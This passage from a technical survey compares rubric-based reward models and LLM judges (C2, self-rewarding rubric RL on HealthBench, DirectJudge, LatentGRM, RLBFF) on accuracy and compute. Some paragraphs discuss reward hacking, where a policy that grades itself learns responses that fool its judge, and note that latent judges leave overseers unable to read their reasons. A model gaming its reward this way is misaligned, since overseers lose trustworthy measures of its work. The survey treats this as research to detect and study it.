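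A single round of DPO with Rubric-ARM captures 6.6 of the 8.6 points that GRPO gains, with 2 judgments per prompt instead of 12. Iterative DPO comes within 0.7 points of GRPO. Single-round DPO with Rubric-ARM also does slightly better on average than GRPO with RM-R1. The two methods may use different training prompts, so the savings are not exact, but GRPO's extra judgments add little here, which is encouraging for anyone with a limited budget.

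A scalar reward model also did nearly as well as RM-R1. *RUBRIC-ARROW* repeats the RM-R1 result and adds other reward models, but averages only IFEval and AlpacaEval. The starting policy scores 56.1, GRPO with the scalar model Skywork 63.0, and GRPO with RM-R1 63.2. RUBRIC-ARROW's own system scores 65.4, and Rubric-ARM's published scores average 65.7. The scalar model, which generates no text, thus gave most of the improvement, and RM-R1's long reasoning added only 0.2 points. The rubric systems scored two to three points higher than either. Neither paper gives margins of error for these runs.

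### Good and bad rubrics

The two-model design doesn't by itself make a judge accurate. In the Rubric-ARM paper, an untrained Qwen3-8B that writes and applies its own rubrics averages 58.9%, 15.9 points below Rubric-ARM. That gap includes improvements in both the rubrics and the judge.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, isolate the effect of rubric quality. They first trained reasoning judges without rubrics, using GRPO on 5,000 preference pairs. The original Qwen3-8B or Tulu3-8B wrote five rubrics for each case in the hard part of RM-Bench, and GPT-5 scored each rubric from 1 to 5. They kept 300 cases that had both a good rubric (4 or 5) and a bad one (1 or 2), and tested the same judges with each kind.

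| Rubric | Judge based on Qwen3-8B | Judge based on Tulu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 50.3 |
| Random | 62.4 | 48.3 |
| Good | 74.7 | 58.5 |
| Bad | 49.3 | 39.6 |

A good rubric raised the Qwen judge's accuracy by almost 14 points, and a bad one lowered it by almost 12. A randomly chosen rubric made little difference on average, so the tokens used for it were mostly wasted. Bad rubrics can also make stronger judges less accurate. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 13 points compared with using no rubric.

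One bad rubric in *C2* is for a request to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays without extra data structures. One criterion requires the response to store the results in a list and another requires it not to, so no response can satisfy both. The good rubric for the same request applies the restriction consistently and also covers whether the code works.

In other cases, though, a rubric is good because it contains the answer. For a problem about two numbers with a given greatest common divisor and least common multiple, C2's generator writes a rubric that checks whether the response finds the minimum sum to be 72 or gives an incorrect value such as 120. The generator has already solved the problem, so the judge only needs to look for the number. GPT-5 also had access to both responses when it scored the rubrics, and its instructions favoured rubrics that separate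 them correctly. The gain from good rubrics therefore partly reflects the benefit of giving the judge the answer.

### How C2 learns which rubrics to trust

C2 creates its training data by measuring how a rubric changes the original model's verdict. Let $c$ be the prompt with its two responses, $l$ the correct label and $\bar{l}$ the wrong one. The margin without a rubric is

$$m_\emptyset = \log p(l \mid c) - \log p(\bar{l} \mid c),$$

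and $m(r)$ is the same difference when the model also reads rubric $r$. A positive margin means that the model favours the right response. For each pair, the model writes 16 rubrics. A rubric is helpful if $m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset)$ and misleading if $m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$.

Suppose the margin without a rubric is 0.5, or a 62% probability of the right verdict. A rubric that raises the margin to 1.5 is helpful, and one that lowers it to −0.8 is misleading. One that lowers it to 0.2 is neither, because the model becomes less confident but its verdict doesn't change. C2 keeps the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one, and discards the pair if repeated sampling doesn't produce both kinds.

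DPO then trains the generator to prefer the helpful rubric to the misleading one. GRPO trains the judge on cases with no rubric, a helpful rubric or a misleading rubric. When there is a rubric, the judge must label it helpful or misleading before giving its verdict. The reward gives a weight of 0.6 to the correct verdict, 0.3 to the correct rubric label and 0.1 to the format. At inference, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, C2 discards that judgment and runs the judge again without the rubric.

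The next table compares C2 with a reasoning judge trained on the same preference data. The average covers RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B, RM-Bench | Qwen3-8B, average | Tulu3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no rubric | 80.1 | 75.0 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning judge, no rubric | 81.3 | 74.7 | 55.0 |
| Reasoning judge, original model's rubrics | 81.3 | 75.6 | 52.8 |
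| Reasoning judge, rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 84.6 | 78.4 | 70.4 |
| C2 | 87.8 | 78.5 | 58.3 |

C2 improves on the reasoning judge by 3.8 points with Qwen3 and 3.3 with Tulu3. The original Qwen3 model does about as well as the trained reasoning judge, so that judge is not an especially strong baseline. Rubrics from Qwen3-32B help the Tulu3 judge far more than C2's training does. This fits the idea that rubrics partly pass on answers, since the larger model can solve problems that Tulu3 cannot.

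Learning to reject rubrics seems to matter more than learning to write them. C2 with Qwen3 averages 83.5% on the three benchmarks in the ablation study. The average falls to 82.0% with the untrained generator, 81.2% with a judge that can't assess rubrics, and 80.7% when both models train without misleading examples. The ability to reject rubrics also limits the damage from bad ones. When Kawabata and Sugawara increased the share of bad rubrics from 10% to 90%, the reasoning judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%.

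Training does improve the generator, however. In a blind check of 80 rubrics from each Qwen3 generator, training raised the share without errors from 35% to 52.5% and cut the share that were ambiguous from 34% to 5%. But the share with requirements beyond the prompt rose from 12.5% to 19%. Nearly half of the trained generator's rubrics still had some error, which helps explain why the judge needs a way to reject them.

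### What C2 costs

With Qwen3-8B, C2 writes an average of 2,465 tokens per RewardBench case and takes 4.8 seconds on one A100. The reasoning judge writes 1,018 tokens and takes 2.0 seconds, so C2 uses about 2.4 times as many tokens and as much time. C2's total includes the rubric and its analysis section, the judgment that assesses the rubric and, if C2 rejects the rubric, another judgment. C2 adds a rubric to a long reasoning trace, whereas Rubric-ARM replaces the trace with a rubric.

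Kawabata and Sugawara tested whether the reasoning judge could match C2 when given the same compute. They compared a majority vote of $N$ C2 judgments with one of $2.5N$ reasoning judgments, and C2 stayed about 2 points ahead with Qwen3. But the smallest $N$ was 4, so the reasoning judge always had at least ten votes, and extra votes usually add less as their number grows. If a training run has enough compute for only one C2 judgment per comparison, a test against two or three reasoning votes would be more relevant.

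C2's higher accuracy carried over to DPO. Kawabata and Sugawara sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts and chose training pairs through tournaments. With Qwen3-8B as the policy, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 37.4 to 38.2 with the reasoning judge and to 40.9 with C2. The Arena-Hard score rose from 70.1 to 71.8 with the reasoning judge and to 74.6 with C2. If each tournament took seven comparisons, choosing the pairs took about 190 A100-hours with C2 and about 80 with the reasoning judge. The extra 110 hours might be acceptable, because all the judging happens before training.

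Online training would use more tokens with C2 because its generator reads both responses before it writes the rubric. Each rubric is specific to that pair, so a training run can't reuse one rubric for every rollout. If six rollouts are each compared with a reference in both orders, the 12 full C2 judgments would take about 29,600 tokens per prompt, compared with 12,200 for the reasoning judge. Sharing a rubric between the two orders would save some of these tokens, but C2 would still need six rubrics per prompt, while Rubric-ARM needs one.

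## Self-rewarding rubric training: when judging takes most of the time

Judging with a rubric still takes a lot of compute if the judge handles each criterion in a separate call and reasons at length every time. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained a policy with such a judge and found that judging took roughly 70 to 80% of the time in each step. Having the policy grade its own responses instead cut step time by about 30% with half as many GPUs, and the resulting policy scored higher.

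### Eleven judgments for each response

The policy is Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that can reason before it answers. It responds to medical conversations from HealthBench and is rewarded according to the benchmark's own rubrics. Ye and colleagues trained it on 4,000 conversations and tested it on the 1,000 hardest, called HealthBench Hard.

Each criterion $i$ carries points $p_i$, which are positive for something the response should do and negative for a fault. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program computes

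$$S = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{met}} p_i}{\sum_{p_i > 0} p_i},\ 0,\ 1\right).$$

In one example, a French-speaking user with no doctor nearby asks how often tetanus boosters are due. The rubric gives 8 points for clarifying where the user lives, because recommendations vary. It subtracts 6 for stating a five-year rule for injuries without naming the country, and 8 for recommending boosters every three to five years. The original model's response didn't clarify where the user lives and stated the five-year rule without naming the country, so it got −6/8, which the formula clips to 0. The trained model's response got full marks. The rubric has no penalty for length, and this response has 15 numbered sections that repeat the same advice many times. It asks for the user's country or city only in the last sentence.

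At first, the judge was a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on. Each step used 32 prompts with four rollouts each, and rubrics average about 11 criteria, so the judge had to make about 1,400 judgments per step before the policy could be updated.

### How much of the step judging takes

In Ye and colleagues' detailed timings, judging took 65% of step time at the start of training and 56% after 1,200 steps, somewhat less than 70 to 80%. The policy's responses were longer by then, which slowed generation. Judging time rose by only 12%, probably because longer responses mainly give the judge more to read, not more to write.

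Other training runs show how much judging's share of the time depends on the setup. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) also trains on HealthBench with one call per criterion, but turns off the judge's reasoning. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores with an overall score from the same judge. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a small judge and allows much longer responses. In the table, "A3B" means the judge activates only about 3 billion of its parameters per token.

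| Training run | Judge | Response limit (tokens) | Judging share of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, early | Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 6,144 | 65% |
| Ye and colleagues, late | Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 6,144 | 56% |
| *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* | Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 4,096 | 52% |
| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 8,192 | 44% |
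| Gao and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter model | 16,000 | 7% |

The number of criteria alone doesn't explain these differences. Using the same model and HealthBench grading template as Ye and colleagues' judge, the judge in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* made about four times as many calls per step (5,888) in 60 seconds instead of 254. It ran on one machine, while Ye and colleagues' judge had 32 GPUs. If that machine had eight GPUs, like the one for the policy, each call took about 0.08 GPU-seconds, compared with 5.8 for Ye and colleagues.

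Reasoning is probably the main cause of this 70-fold gap. A judge that doesn't reason writes only a short explanation and a verdict. Batch size matters too, because each GPU in Ye and colleagues' run handled only about 44 calls, and many GPUs may have sat idle while a few long traces finished.

### The policy as its own judge

In the self-rewarding version, the policy generates rollouts and then receives each one with the grading prompt and a single criterion. Its verdicts go into the same formula, and GRPO updates the policy as before. The update trains the policy only on its responses, but the judge changes too, because both roles use the same parameters.

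| | Frozen judge | Policy as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 64 | 32 |
| Step time, early | 390 s | 254 s |
| Judging time, early | 254 s | 130 s |
| Step time, late | 510 s | 381 s |
| Judging time, late | 285 s | 138 s |
| GPU-hours per step, early | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| GPU-hours per step, late | 9.1 | 3.4 |

Ye and colleagues report a time saving of up to 30%, although their step times give 35% early in training and 25% late. The saving in GPU-hours is about twice as large because the same 32 GPUs do both jobs in turn, which avoids splitting a larger group into halves that sit idle while waiting for each other.

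This doesn't explain why judging itself became twice as fast, since it had 32 GPUs in both versions. The policy still makes about 1,400 judgments, and its traces should be about as long because it has barely changed from the frozen judge in the first 40 steps. Judging likely sped up because the policy generated text with each copy of the model split across four GPUs, whereas the frozen judge's settings suggest a full copy on each GPU.

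Splitting a copy of the model across four GPUs reduces the time per token, because each GPU loads only a quarter of the weights. On A100s, a 4,000-token trace from a 32-billion-parameter model would take at least 125 seconds on one GPU and about 31 seconds on four, ignoring communication time. A frozen judge could also be split this way, and it could share the policy's GPUs, as in Gao and colleagues' system. That system keeps part of the judge's weights in ordinary memory and loads them layer by layer. Much of the speed-up may therefore be available without self-grading.

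Self-rewarding's effect on quality is harder to get in other ways. GPT-4.1 graded the final policies on HealthBench Hard from 0 to 100. The original Qwen3-32B scored 14.7, the policy trained with the frozen judge scored 44.6, and two self-rewarding policies scored 48.6 and 50.0. The two self-rewarding runs differed only in the sampling temperature for grading, which hardly affects Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a judge. The 1.4-point difference between them may be mostly noise, but their lead over the frozen-judge policy is larger, at least 4 points.

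### Does the policy stay a reliable judge?

A model that grades its own responses may miss its own errors. If it has learned a false medical claim, it can write the claim and then score it as correct. Training makes such responses more likely, and may also make the judge more lenient because the judge changes too. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that earlier self-rewarding methods could accumulate bias in this way. To address this, they score each response against many specific criteria from experts, which leaves less room for the model's own preferences to affect the score than a general question about quality would.

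They also checked the judge against physicians' verdicts, using macro F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". Qwen3-32B scored 0.670 before training and 0.675 after training with the frozen judge. In the self-rewarding run, agreement didn't decline, and it tended to rise as responses got longer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, so the policy was a slightly weaker judge both before and after training.

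This is good evidence that training didn't damage the model's general grading ability, but weaker evidence that the grades were right during training. The physicians judged a fixed set of responses, and the policy could learn to write new ones that fool the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests for this more directly by having three frontier models grade the policy's own responses with the same rubrics. Any gap between their scores and the training judge's scores points to reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judging errors in training, reports that with one weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%, while a strong judge showed no such trend.

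Such a severe failure is unlikely here, because GPT-4.1, an outside judge, also measured large gains on new questions from HealthBench Hard. But GPT-4.1 used the same kind of rubric, so it couldn't penalize faults that the rubrics leave out. Communication quality, which some of the rubrics do cover, fell as responses became longer and less readable.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often judges wrongly pass failed criteria in their own responses, compared with responses from unrelated models. On HealthBench, the ratio was 1.54 for GPT-5 but 0.96, 1.06 and 1.12 for three Qwen3 models. I expect even a large bias to do little harm in GRPO if it is uniform, because every response in a group comes from the same policy. The bias matters when it favours some of the policy's responses over others, for example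 when only half of them contain a false belief that the judge shares.

The frozen judge in Ye and colleagues' comparison is also a copy of the original policy, so the comparison doesn't test self-grading against an independent judge. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* comes closer by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different judges, using a method that shows the policy some of the criteria early in training. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the policy's score on 500 HealthBench conversations rose from 23.4 to 45.3. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, it rose to 56.4. A weak model can therefore learn a lot from a judge of its own kind, but in this case it gained about a third less than with the larger judge.

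For weaker models, Ye and colleagues suggest also training the policy to judge, using examples graded by another model. Adding 1,000 examples graded by GPT-4.1 raised Qwen3-8B's score on HealthBench Hard from 35.4 to 38.0, with Qwen3-32B as the grader, but lowered the larger policy's score.

### Hiding the wait

A training system can also keep a separate judge and run it in the background. *Every Activation Boosted*, the technical report on the Ling models of up to a trillion parameters, describes a reward service that handles 40,000 requests at once. Better scheduling raised its throughput by 39%, and running it asynchronously cut training time by up to 30%. The service also runs code and applies fixed rules, so the 30% isn't from rubric judging alone. Where the saving reached 30%, waiting for rewards must have taken at least 30% of training time, because running the service in the background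 can't save more than the time spent waiting.

With overlap, the service does just as much judging as before, although the saving looks like the one in self-rewarding training. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, generation takes 40 seconds, judging 60 and the update 15. Perfect overlap of generation and judging would cut the step from 115 seconds to 75, but the policy's GPUs would still wait 20 seconds for the judge. Overlap would have helped even less in the early steps of Ye and colleagues' run, where judging alone took 254 seconds, as long as a whole step with self-grading. The update would have added to that time.

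Overlapping generation with judging saves less time in practice than in theory. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports 156 seconds for generation, 247 for judging and 160 for everything else, or 563 in total. Perfect overlap would have reduced the total to 407 seconds. The measured time was 449 seconds, so the system achieved about three-quarters of the possible saving.

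Gao and colleagues judge each response as soon as it is finished, while the policy is still writing longer ones from the same batch. All the scores arrive before the update, so the policy doesn't learn from outdated responses, unlike in Chen and colleagues' proposal for RM-R1. Three-quarters of the responses in Gao and colleagues' tests had fewer than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest ran to 16,000, which left plenty of time to judge the shorter ones. Asynchronous judging made training 1.48 times as fast for a policy with 7 billion parameters, 1.35 times for 14 billion and 1.18 times for 32 billion. The larger policies also had higher response limits, so generation took more of the step and there was less waiting to remove.

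A judge can add little time to each training step and still require much more computation. With a faster judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the asynchronous system in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* took 337 seconds per step, 7.7% longer than training with simple rules. The paper's usual setup has 16 GPUs for the policy and 16 more for the judge. If the timed runs used this setup, each step took more than twice as many GPU-hours as a step with simple rules.

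### Reducing the work

Total computation falls only if there are fewer judgments or each one takes less computation. The simplest change is to use a lighter judge, but this can make the trained policy worse. When *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* replaced Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, judging time fell from 60 seconds to 18, but the trained policy's score fell from 56.4 to 48.9. The paper calls this a slight degradation, though it is nearly a quarter of the improvement from training. The two judges agreed with human experts almost equally often, so checking their grading accuracy wouldn't have predicted the loss.

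It may be safer to save computation on particular criteria. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* turns reasoning off for criteria with low weights, which had no noticeable effect on reward quality in preliminary trials. It also generates small programs to check requirements such as word counts. These programs take less computation than a judge model, and adding them raised accuracy on RewardBench 2's test of precise instruction following from 44.2% to 53.8%. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to select which criteria to judge, treating each verdict as evidence about the response's overall quality.

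Turning reasoning off for every criterion would save much more. In Ye and colleagues' test, this lowered Qwen3-32B's agreement with physicians only from 0.670 to 0.660. They didn't report a training run with a non-reasoning judge, but *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* did. Its 7-billion-parameter policy, trained with ordinary GRPO and Qwen3-32B as the judge, improved from 23.4 to 52.0.

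## DirectJudge and LatentGRM: the same rubric without a written evaluation

A judge that has a rubric may not need to write an evaluation. *Judging in Latent Space* tests this with three judges trained from Qwen3-8B on OpenRubrics data and given identical rubrics. The retrained Rubric-RM writes a justification for each criterion before giving its verdict. *DirectJudge* reads the same request, rubric and responses but outputs only "Response A" or "Response B". *LatentGRM* replaces the written evaluation with a short series of numerical vectors.

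With one vote each, DirectJudge averaged 69.8% across four sets of benchmark cases, compared with 67.4% for Rubric-RM and 70.4% for LatentGRM. Writing an evaluation helped on the hardest chat comparisons and made voting more useful, but it didn't raise the average single-vote score.

### How LatentGRM shortens an evaluation

When a language model writes a token, it converts the token into a vector, its *embedding*, before the next step. In *latent reasoning*, the model passes on a vector that can blend several tokens instead of choosing one. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, developed the version that LatentGRM builds on. On maths problems, it made chains of reasoning 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter.

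LatentGRM's training starts from 35,612 written evaluations, which average 773 tokens. A program cuts each one into chunks of about eight tokens. It first separates the evaluation into blocks, such as the assessment of one criterion for one response, and sets the number of chunks for each block. It then shifts the cuts towards the ends of sentences and clauses. A chunk can have 4 to 16 tokens, and 86% have 6 to 10.

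An *encoder*, adapted from the Qwen model, produces one vector per chunk. It reads the case and the evaluation up to the end of the chunk, then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The ten most probable tokens form the set $S_i$. After rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, the system uses them as weights $\alpha_{i,v}$ in an average of the embeddings $E_v$:

$$z_i = \sum_{v \in S_i} \alpha_{i,v} E_v.$$

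For example, if "Met" had a weight of 0.7 and "correct" 0.3, the vector would lie between their embeddings, closer to "Met". The encoder reads the evaluation from the beginning, so each vector can summarize everything up to that point, not just its own eight tokens.

A *decoder* then reads the case and the first few vectors and learns to write the rest of the evaluation and the verdict. Training also uses the decoder's errors to adjust the encoder, so the vectors come to contain the information that the rest of the evaluation depends on.

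Until the last stage, making the vectors requires a written evaluation. In the last stage, the decoder becomes the judge and learns to produce the vectors itself. At each step it predicts the weights for the next vector from the case and the earlier vectors, and after the last vector it gives the verdict. Random noise in the weights discourages the judge from memorizing its targets. It also makes repeated runs differ at inference, so their verdicts can be combined by voting. The judge stops when an end marker is its most probable next token, or after 256 steps.

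LatentGRM trains for 18 passes through the data across its two stages, while DirectJudge trains for two. Some of the difference in accuracy between them could come from the additional training.

### Accuracy with and without the text

The table gives the full comparison. Chat and Chat Hard come from RewardBench, and Precise IF and Focus come from RewardBench 2. Focus tests staying on topic.

| Judge | Votes | Chat | Chat Hard | Precise IF | Focus | Mean |
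|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge | 1 | 90.92 | 67.21 | 35.94 | 85.15 | 69.8 |
| DirectJudge | 5 | 91.62 | 67.43 | 41.56 | 86.57 | 71.8 |
| DirectJudge | 9 | 90.78 | 67.56 | 41.25 | 86.47 | 71.5 |
| Rubric-RM | 1 | 89.80 | 69.80 | 31.90 | 77.90 | 67.4 |
| Rubric-RM | 5 | 91.80 | 70.50 | 45.00 | 81.10 | 72.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 9 | 91.78 | 70.39 | 45.68 | 82.53 | 72.6 |
| LatentGRM | 1 | 88.70 | 70.50 | 37.90 | 84.60 | 70.4 |
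| LatentGRM | 5 | 89.90 | 73.00 | 43.40 | 87.50 | 73.5 |
| LatentGRM | 9 | 90.08 | 73.24 | 43.50 | 87.68 | 73.6 |

With one vote, DirectJudge beats Rubric-RM on Chat, Precise IF and Focus, and loses by 2.6 points on Chat Hard. Its overall lead of 2.5 points comes mostly from Focus and would be 0.9 points without it. The 4-point lead on Precise IF is also uncertain, because the test has only 160 prompts. With both response orders counted, that lead is about 13 results out of 320.

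DirectJudge and LatentGRM, which skip the written evaluation, both score about seven points higher than Rubric-RM on Focus. Going through the criteria one by one may give an off-topic response too much credit for clarity and tone. The gap could also come from training, because ordinary fine-tuning on written evaluations spreads the learning over hundreds of tokens, and only a few of them are the verdict. DirectJudge learns only from the verdict, and LatentGRM's training gives the verdict and its end markers as much weight as all the vectors together. Training a version of Rubric-RM with more weight on the verdict would help separate these explanations.

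Across the paper's eight sets of cases, LatentGRM scores 66.7% with one vote and 69.0% with five, compared with 65.0% and 68.1% for Rubric-RM. The five-vote lead comes entirely from Focus, since both judges average 66.3% on the other seven sets. As in the OpenRubrics tests, none of the sets is devoted to maths or safety.

### Why voting helps DirectJudge less

Five votes add 4.8 points to Rubric-RM's mean but only 2.0 to DirectJudge's. More than two-thirds of Rubric-RM's gain comes from Precise IF, where the judge apparently gets credit only if it prefers the good response to each of three others. Voting can raise this score a lot by removing a modest number of random errors. For example, if a judge's errors are independent, raising its accuracy on each comparison from 68% to 77% would raise its chance of getting all three right from 31% to 46%.

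The two judges also vote differently. For a judge that writes a trace $J$ about a case $x$, the overall probability of verdict $v$ is

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_J P(J \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, J).$$

Each vote samples one trace instead of computing this sum, and the majority approximates the result over all possible traces. DirectJudge has no trace to sample, so it computes $P(v \mid x)$ directly. If its votes are ordinary samples from these probabilities, they only estimate which verdict is more probable, and one forward pass already gives that. Consistent with this, nine votes score no better than five.

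So DirectJudge could probably reach about 71.8% in a single pass by always choosing the more likely verdict. Rubric-RM needs five traces, or about 3,300 tokens, to reach 72.1%.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that these probabilities also help judges with no special training. In 92 of 120 comparisons, averaging the possible judgments, weighted by probability, was more accurate than taking the most likely one. When the judges gave scores, skipping the written reasoning was better in 30 of 40 cases, partly because reasoning tends to make the final probabilities more extreme, which hides slight preferences.

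Reasoning was important, however, for smaller models choosing the better of two responses. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench, while GPT-4o rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. DirectJudge is also a small pairwise judge but does well without reasoning, so training on verdicts seems to make up for much of what a small model without that training gains from writing out its reasoning.

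Chat Hard is the exception, where DirectJudge stays near 67% however many votes it gets, while LatentGRM reaches 73.0% with five. LatentGRM gets about 50 more of the 912 judgments right, so some computation between reading and deciding seems to help on these pairs, even when it produces no text.

### Do the vectors affect the verdict?

LatentGRM could in principle choose a winner while reading the prompt and then generate vectors that don't affect the choice. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found something close to this in Coconut, an earlier latent reasoning method. When they removed the latent steps from four small language models fine-tuned on logic puzzles, accuracy fell by at most one point. The models had learned to find the answer in a single pass and copy it through the remaining steps. In a model trained from scratch, removing the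 steps cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%, so latent steps can contribute to the answer under other training conditions.

The LatentGRM paper tests its judge by changing one criterion in the rubric for each of 398 response pairs. In one case, the user asks who created Superman. One response gives the names and the year in a sentence, and the other adds details about the first comic and the publisher. The original criterion is conciseness, and the edited one is enriching detail, which favours the longer response.

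Such edits raised the log-odds of the favoured response by 4.58 on average, enough to raise a 50% probability to 99%. The developers then put the original rubric back in the prompt but kept the vectors generated under the edited one. The log-odds still rose by 2.75, enough to raise 50% to 94%. Rewording a criterion without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect. The transplanted vectors had little influence at first and more as the series went on, which is some evidence that the judge doesn't just make a decision at the start and copy it from then on.

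The vectors clearly influence the verdict, but they improve on DirectJudge by only 0.6 points with one vote and 1.7 with five. The gain also depends on where the program cuts the evaluations. A version of LatentGRM with a cut after every eighth token averages 70.0% with one vote and 71.7% with five, about the same as DirectJudge, though it still beats DirectJudge on Chat Hard by 1.8 and 3.4 points.

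### How much time it saves

The next table gives the average length of one evaluation and the total time for five votes on every case. Both judges used vLLM on the same eight GPUs.

| Cases | Rubric-RM tokens | LatentGRM steps | Rubric-RM time | LatentGRM time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 660 | 74 | 540 s | 88 s | 6.15 |
| Chat Hard | 582 | 64 | 590 s | 96 s | 6.11 |
| Precise IF | 721 | 79 | 813 s | 127 s | 6.40 |
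| Focus | 695 | 75 | 2,350 s | 338 s | 6.95 |

LatentGRM takes about a ninth as many steps but runs only six to seven times as fast, because both judges process the same prompt of around 900 tokens. The speedup comes entirely from the shorter evaluation, since the two judges take almost the same time when they generate the same number of steps.

The evaluations are probably easy to shorten because much of their text is a predictable template that Rubric-RM has to fill in the same way each time. A model that had to reconstruct them from the prompt alone, without the vectors, scored 63 out of 100 on a measure of overlapping wording, although it was poor at identifying which criteria the responses met.

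The developers also timed both judges with an ordinary software library instead of vLLM. In that test, LatentGRM was more than eight times as fast as Rubric-RM, but it took 1,002 seconds on Chat, almost twice as long as Rubric-RM took with vLLM. If a judge that writes out its evaluations is slow, it therefore makes sense to improve the serving software before training a latent judge.

These times exclude writing the rubrics, which the generator did once in advance. If a rubric has about 200 tokens, as in the earlier estimate, writing it takes more steps than LatentGRM's whole evaluation. A single judgment with a new rubric would then take about 270 steps instead of 860 tokens, a reduction by a factor of about three rather than nine.

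Sharing the rubric across comparisons restores most of the advantage. In the earlier example, where eight rollouts are each compared with a reference in both orders, Rubric-RM would generate about 10,800 tokens, including one rubric. LatentGRM would need about 1,400 steps, and DirectJudge would need about 230 tokens, nearly all of them for the rubric.

The paper gives no time for DirectJudge. A straight line through the other two judges' times suggests that reading and other fixed work take about 200 of LatentGRM's 650 seconds over the four sets. DirectJudge would then be roughly three times as fast as LatentGRM and close to twenty times as fast as Rubric-RM. This rough estimate makes LatentGRM look less attractive when a point or two of accuracy doesn't matter much.

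### Recovering the reasons

Without a written evaluation, a person can't see why a judge preferred a response. DirectJudge gives only a verdict and its probability. If a policy starts to get high rewards for bad answers, written evaluations might reveal that the judge is misapplying one criterion.

LatentGRM saves its vectors, and a separate model called the *Latent Trace Interpreter* can turn them back into a written evaluation. On 607 test evaluations, the interpreter's text almost always agreed with the original about whether a response met, failed or partly met a criterion. Its F1 score, averaged over the three labels, was 98.9 out of 100, compared with 40.2 for a model without the vectors. Among evaluations that had a full set of labels, the interpreter matched the original on every criterion in 94%.

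In this test, however, the vectors came from the encoder, which took the written evaluation as input. The results measure how much of a known text the vectors preserve, not how faithfully the interpreter explains vectors that the judge produced by itself. Those vectors have no original text to compare against.

Another experiment used the interpreter's text as feedback. A model revised 240 answers without seeing the rubrics, and an outside judge checked the revisions. With no feedback, the revisions met 54.1% of the criteria that the original answers had failed. They met 78.7% with Rubric-RM's evaluations and 80.5% with the interpreter's text. Revisions that used the interpreter's text also failed fewer of the criteria that the original answers had met (1.9%, compared with 4.7% for Rubric-RM's evaluations).

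The reconstructed text evidently helps with revision, but some of this benefit might not come from the vectors. The interpreter also receives the rubric and both responses, so its text can convey the rubric's requirements to the revising model. Feedback from an interpreter without the vectors would have been a good control.

One published error illustrates the risk of trusting such text. The task is to count the arrangements of the letters in MADAM. The answer is $5!/(2!\,2!) = 30$, but one response gives 60. According to the original evaluation, this response applies the formula incorrectly. The interpreter marks the corresponding criterion as met, although its output mentions the wrong calculation two criteria later. It gets the other 15 criteria and the winner right, so a reader could easily miss the mistake.

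The interpreter writes a full evaluation, so running it on every case would cancel the saving. Running it on one case in a hundred should be enough for routine checks and would add only about seven tokens per judgment on average.

### RLBFF: one principle, one token

RLBFF, or reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, uses even less input than DirectJudge. Its reward model reads one response and one principle, such as clarity of expression, instead of two responses and a full rubric. Wang and colleagues train the model to answer whether the response satisfies the principle, and use the reward

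$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}).$$

The model computes both probabilities in one pass. If "Yes" has a probability of 90% and "No" 10%, the reward is 2.2, and if "Yes" has 95%, it is 2.9. So four good rollouts can get different rewards even though the answer is "Yes" for all of them, and GRPO can still learn from them.

The principles come from people's written feedback on about 40,000 pairs of responses. A language model turns each piece of feedback into principles with answers. For example, a complaint that code lacks comments becomes "includes inline comments: no". Wang and colleagues kept only principles that all of a response's annotators had raised in similar terms. That reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning.

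They also trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the same prompts and responses. The table adds its results to the earlier comparison between the one-token model and one that reasons first. It also adds all three models' scores on RM-Bench's hard cases.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | Hard cases | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 89.5 | under 0.1 s |
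| Principle, one token | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 91.6 | under 0.1 s |
| Principle, with reasoning | 86.2 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 83.8 | over 10 s |

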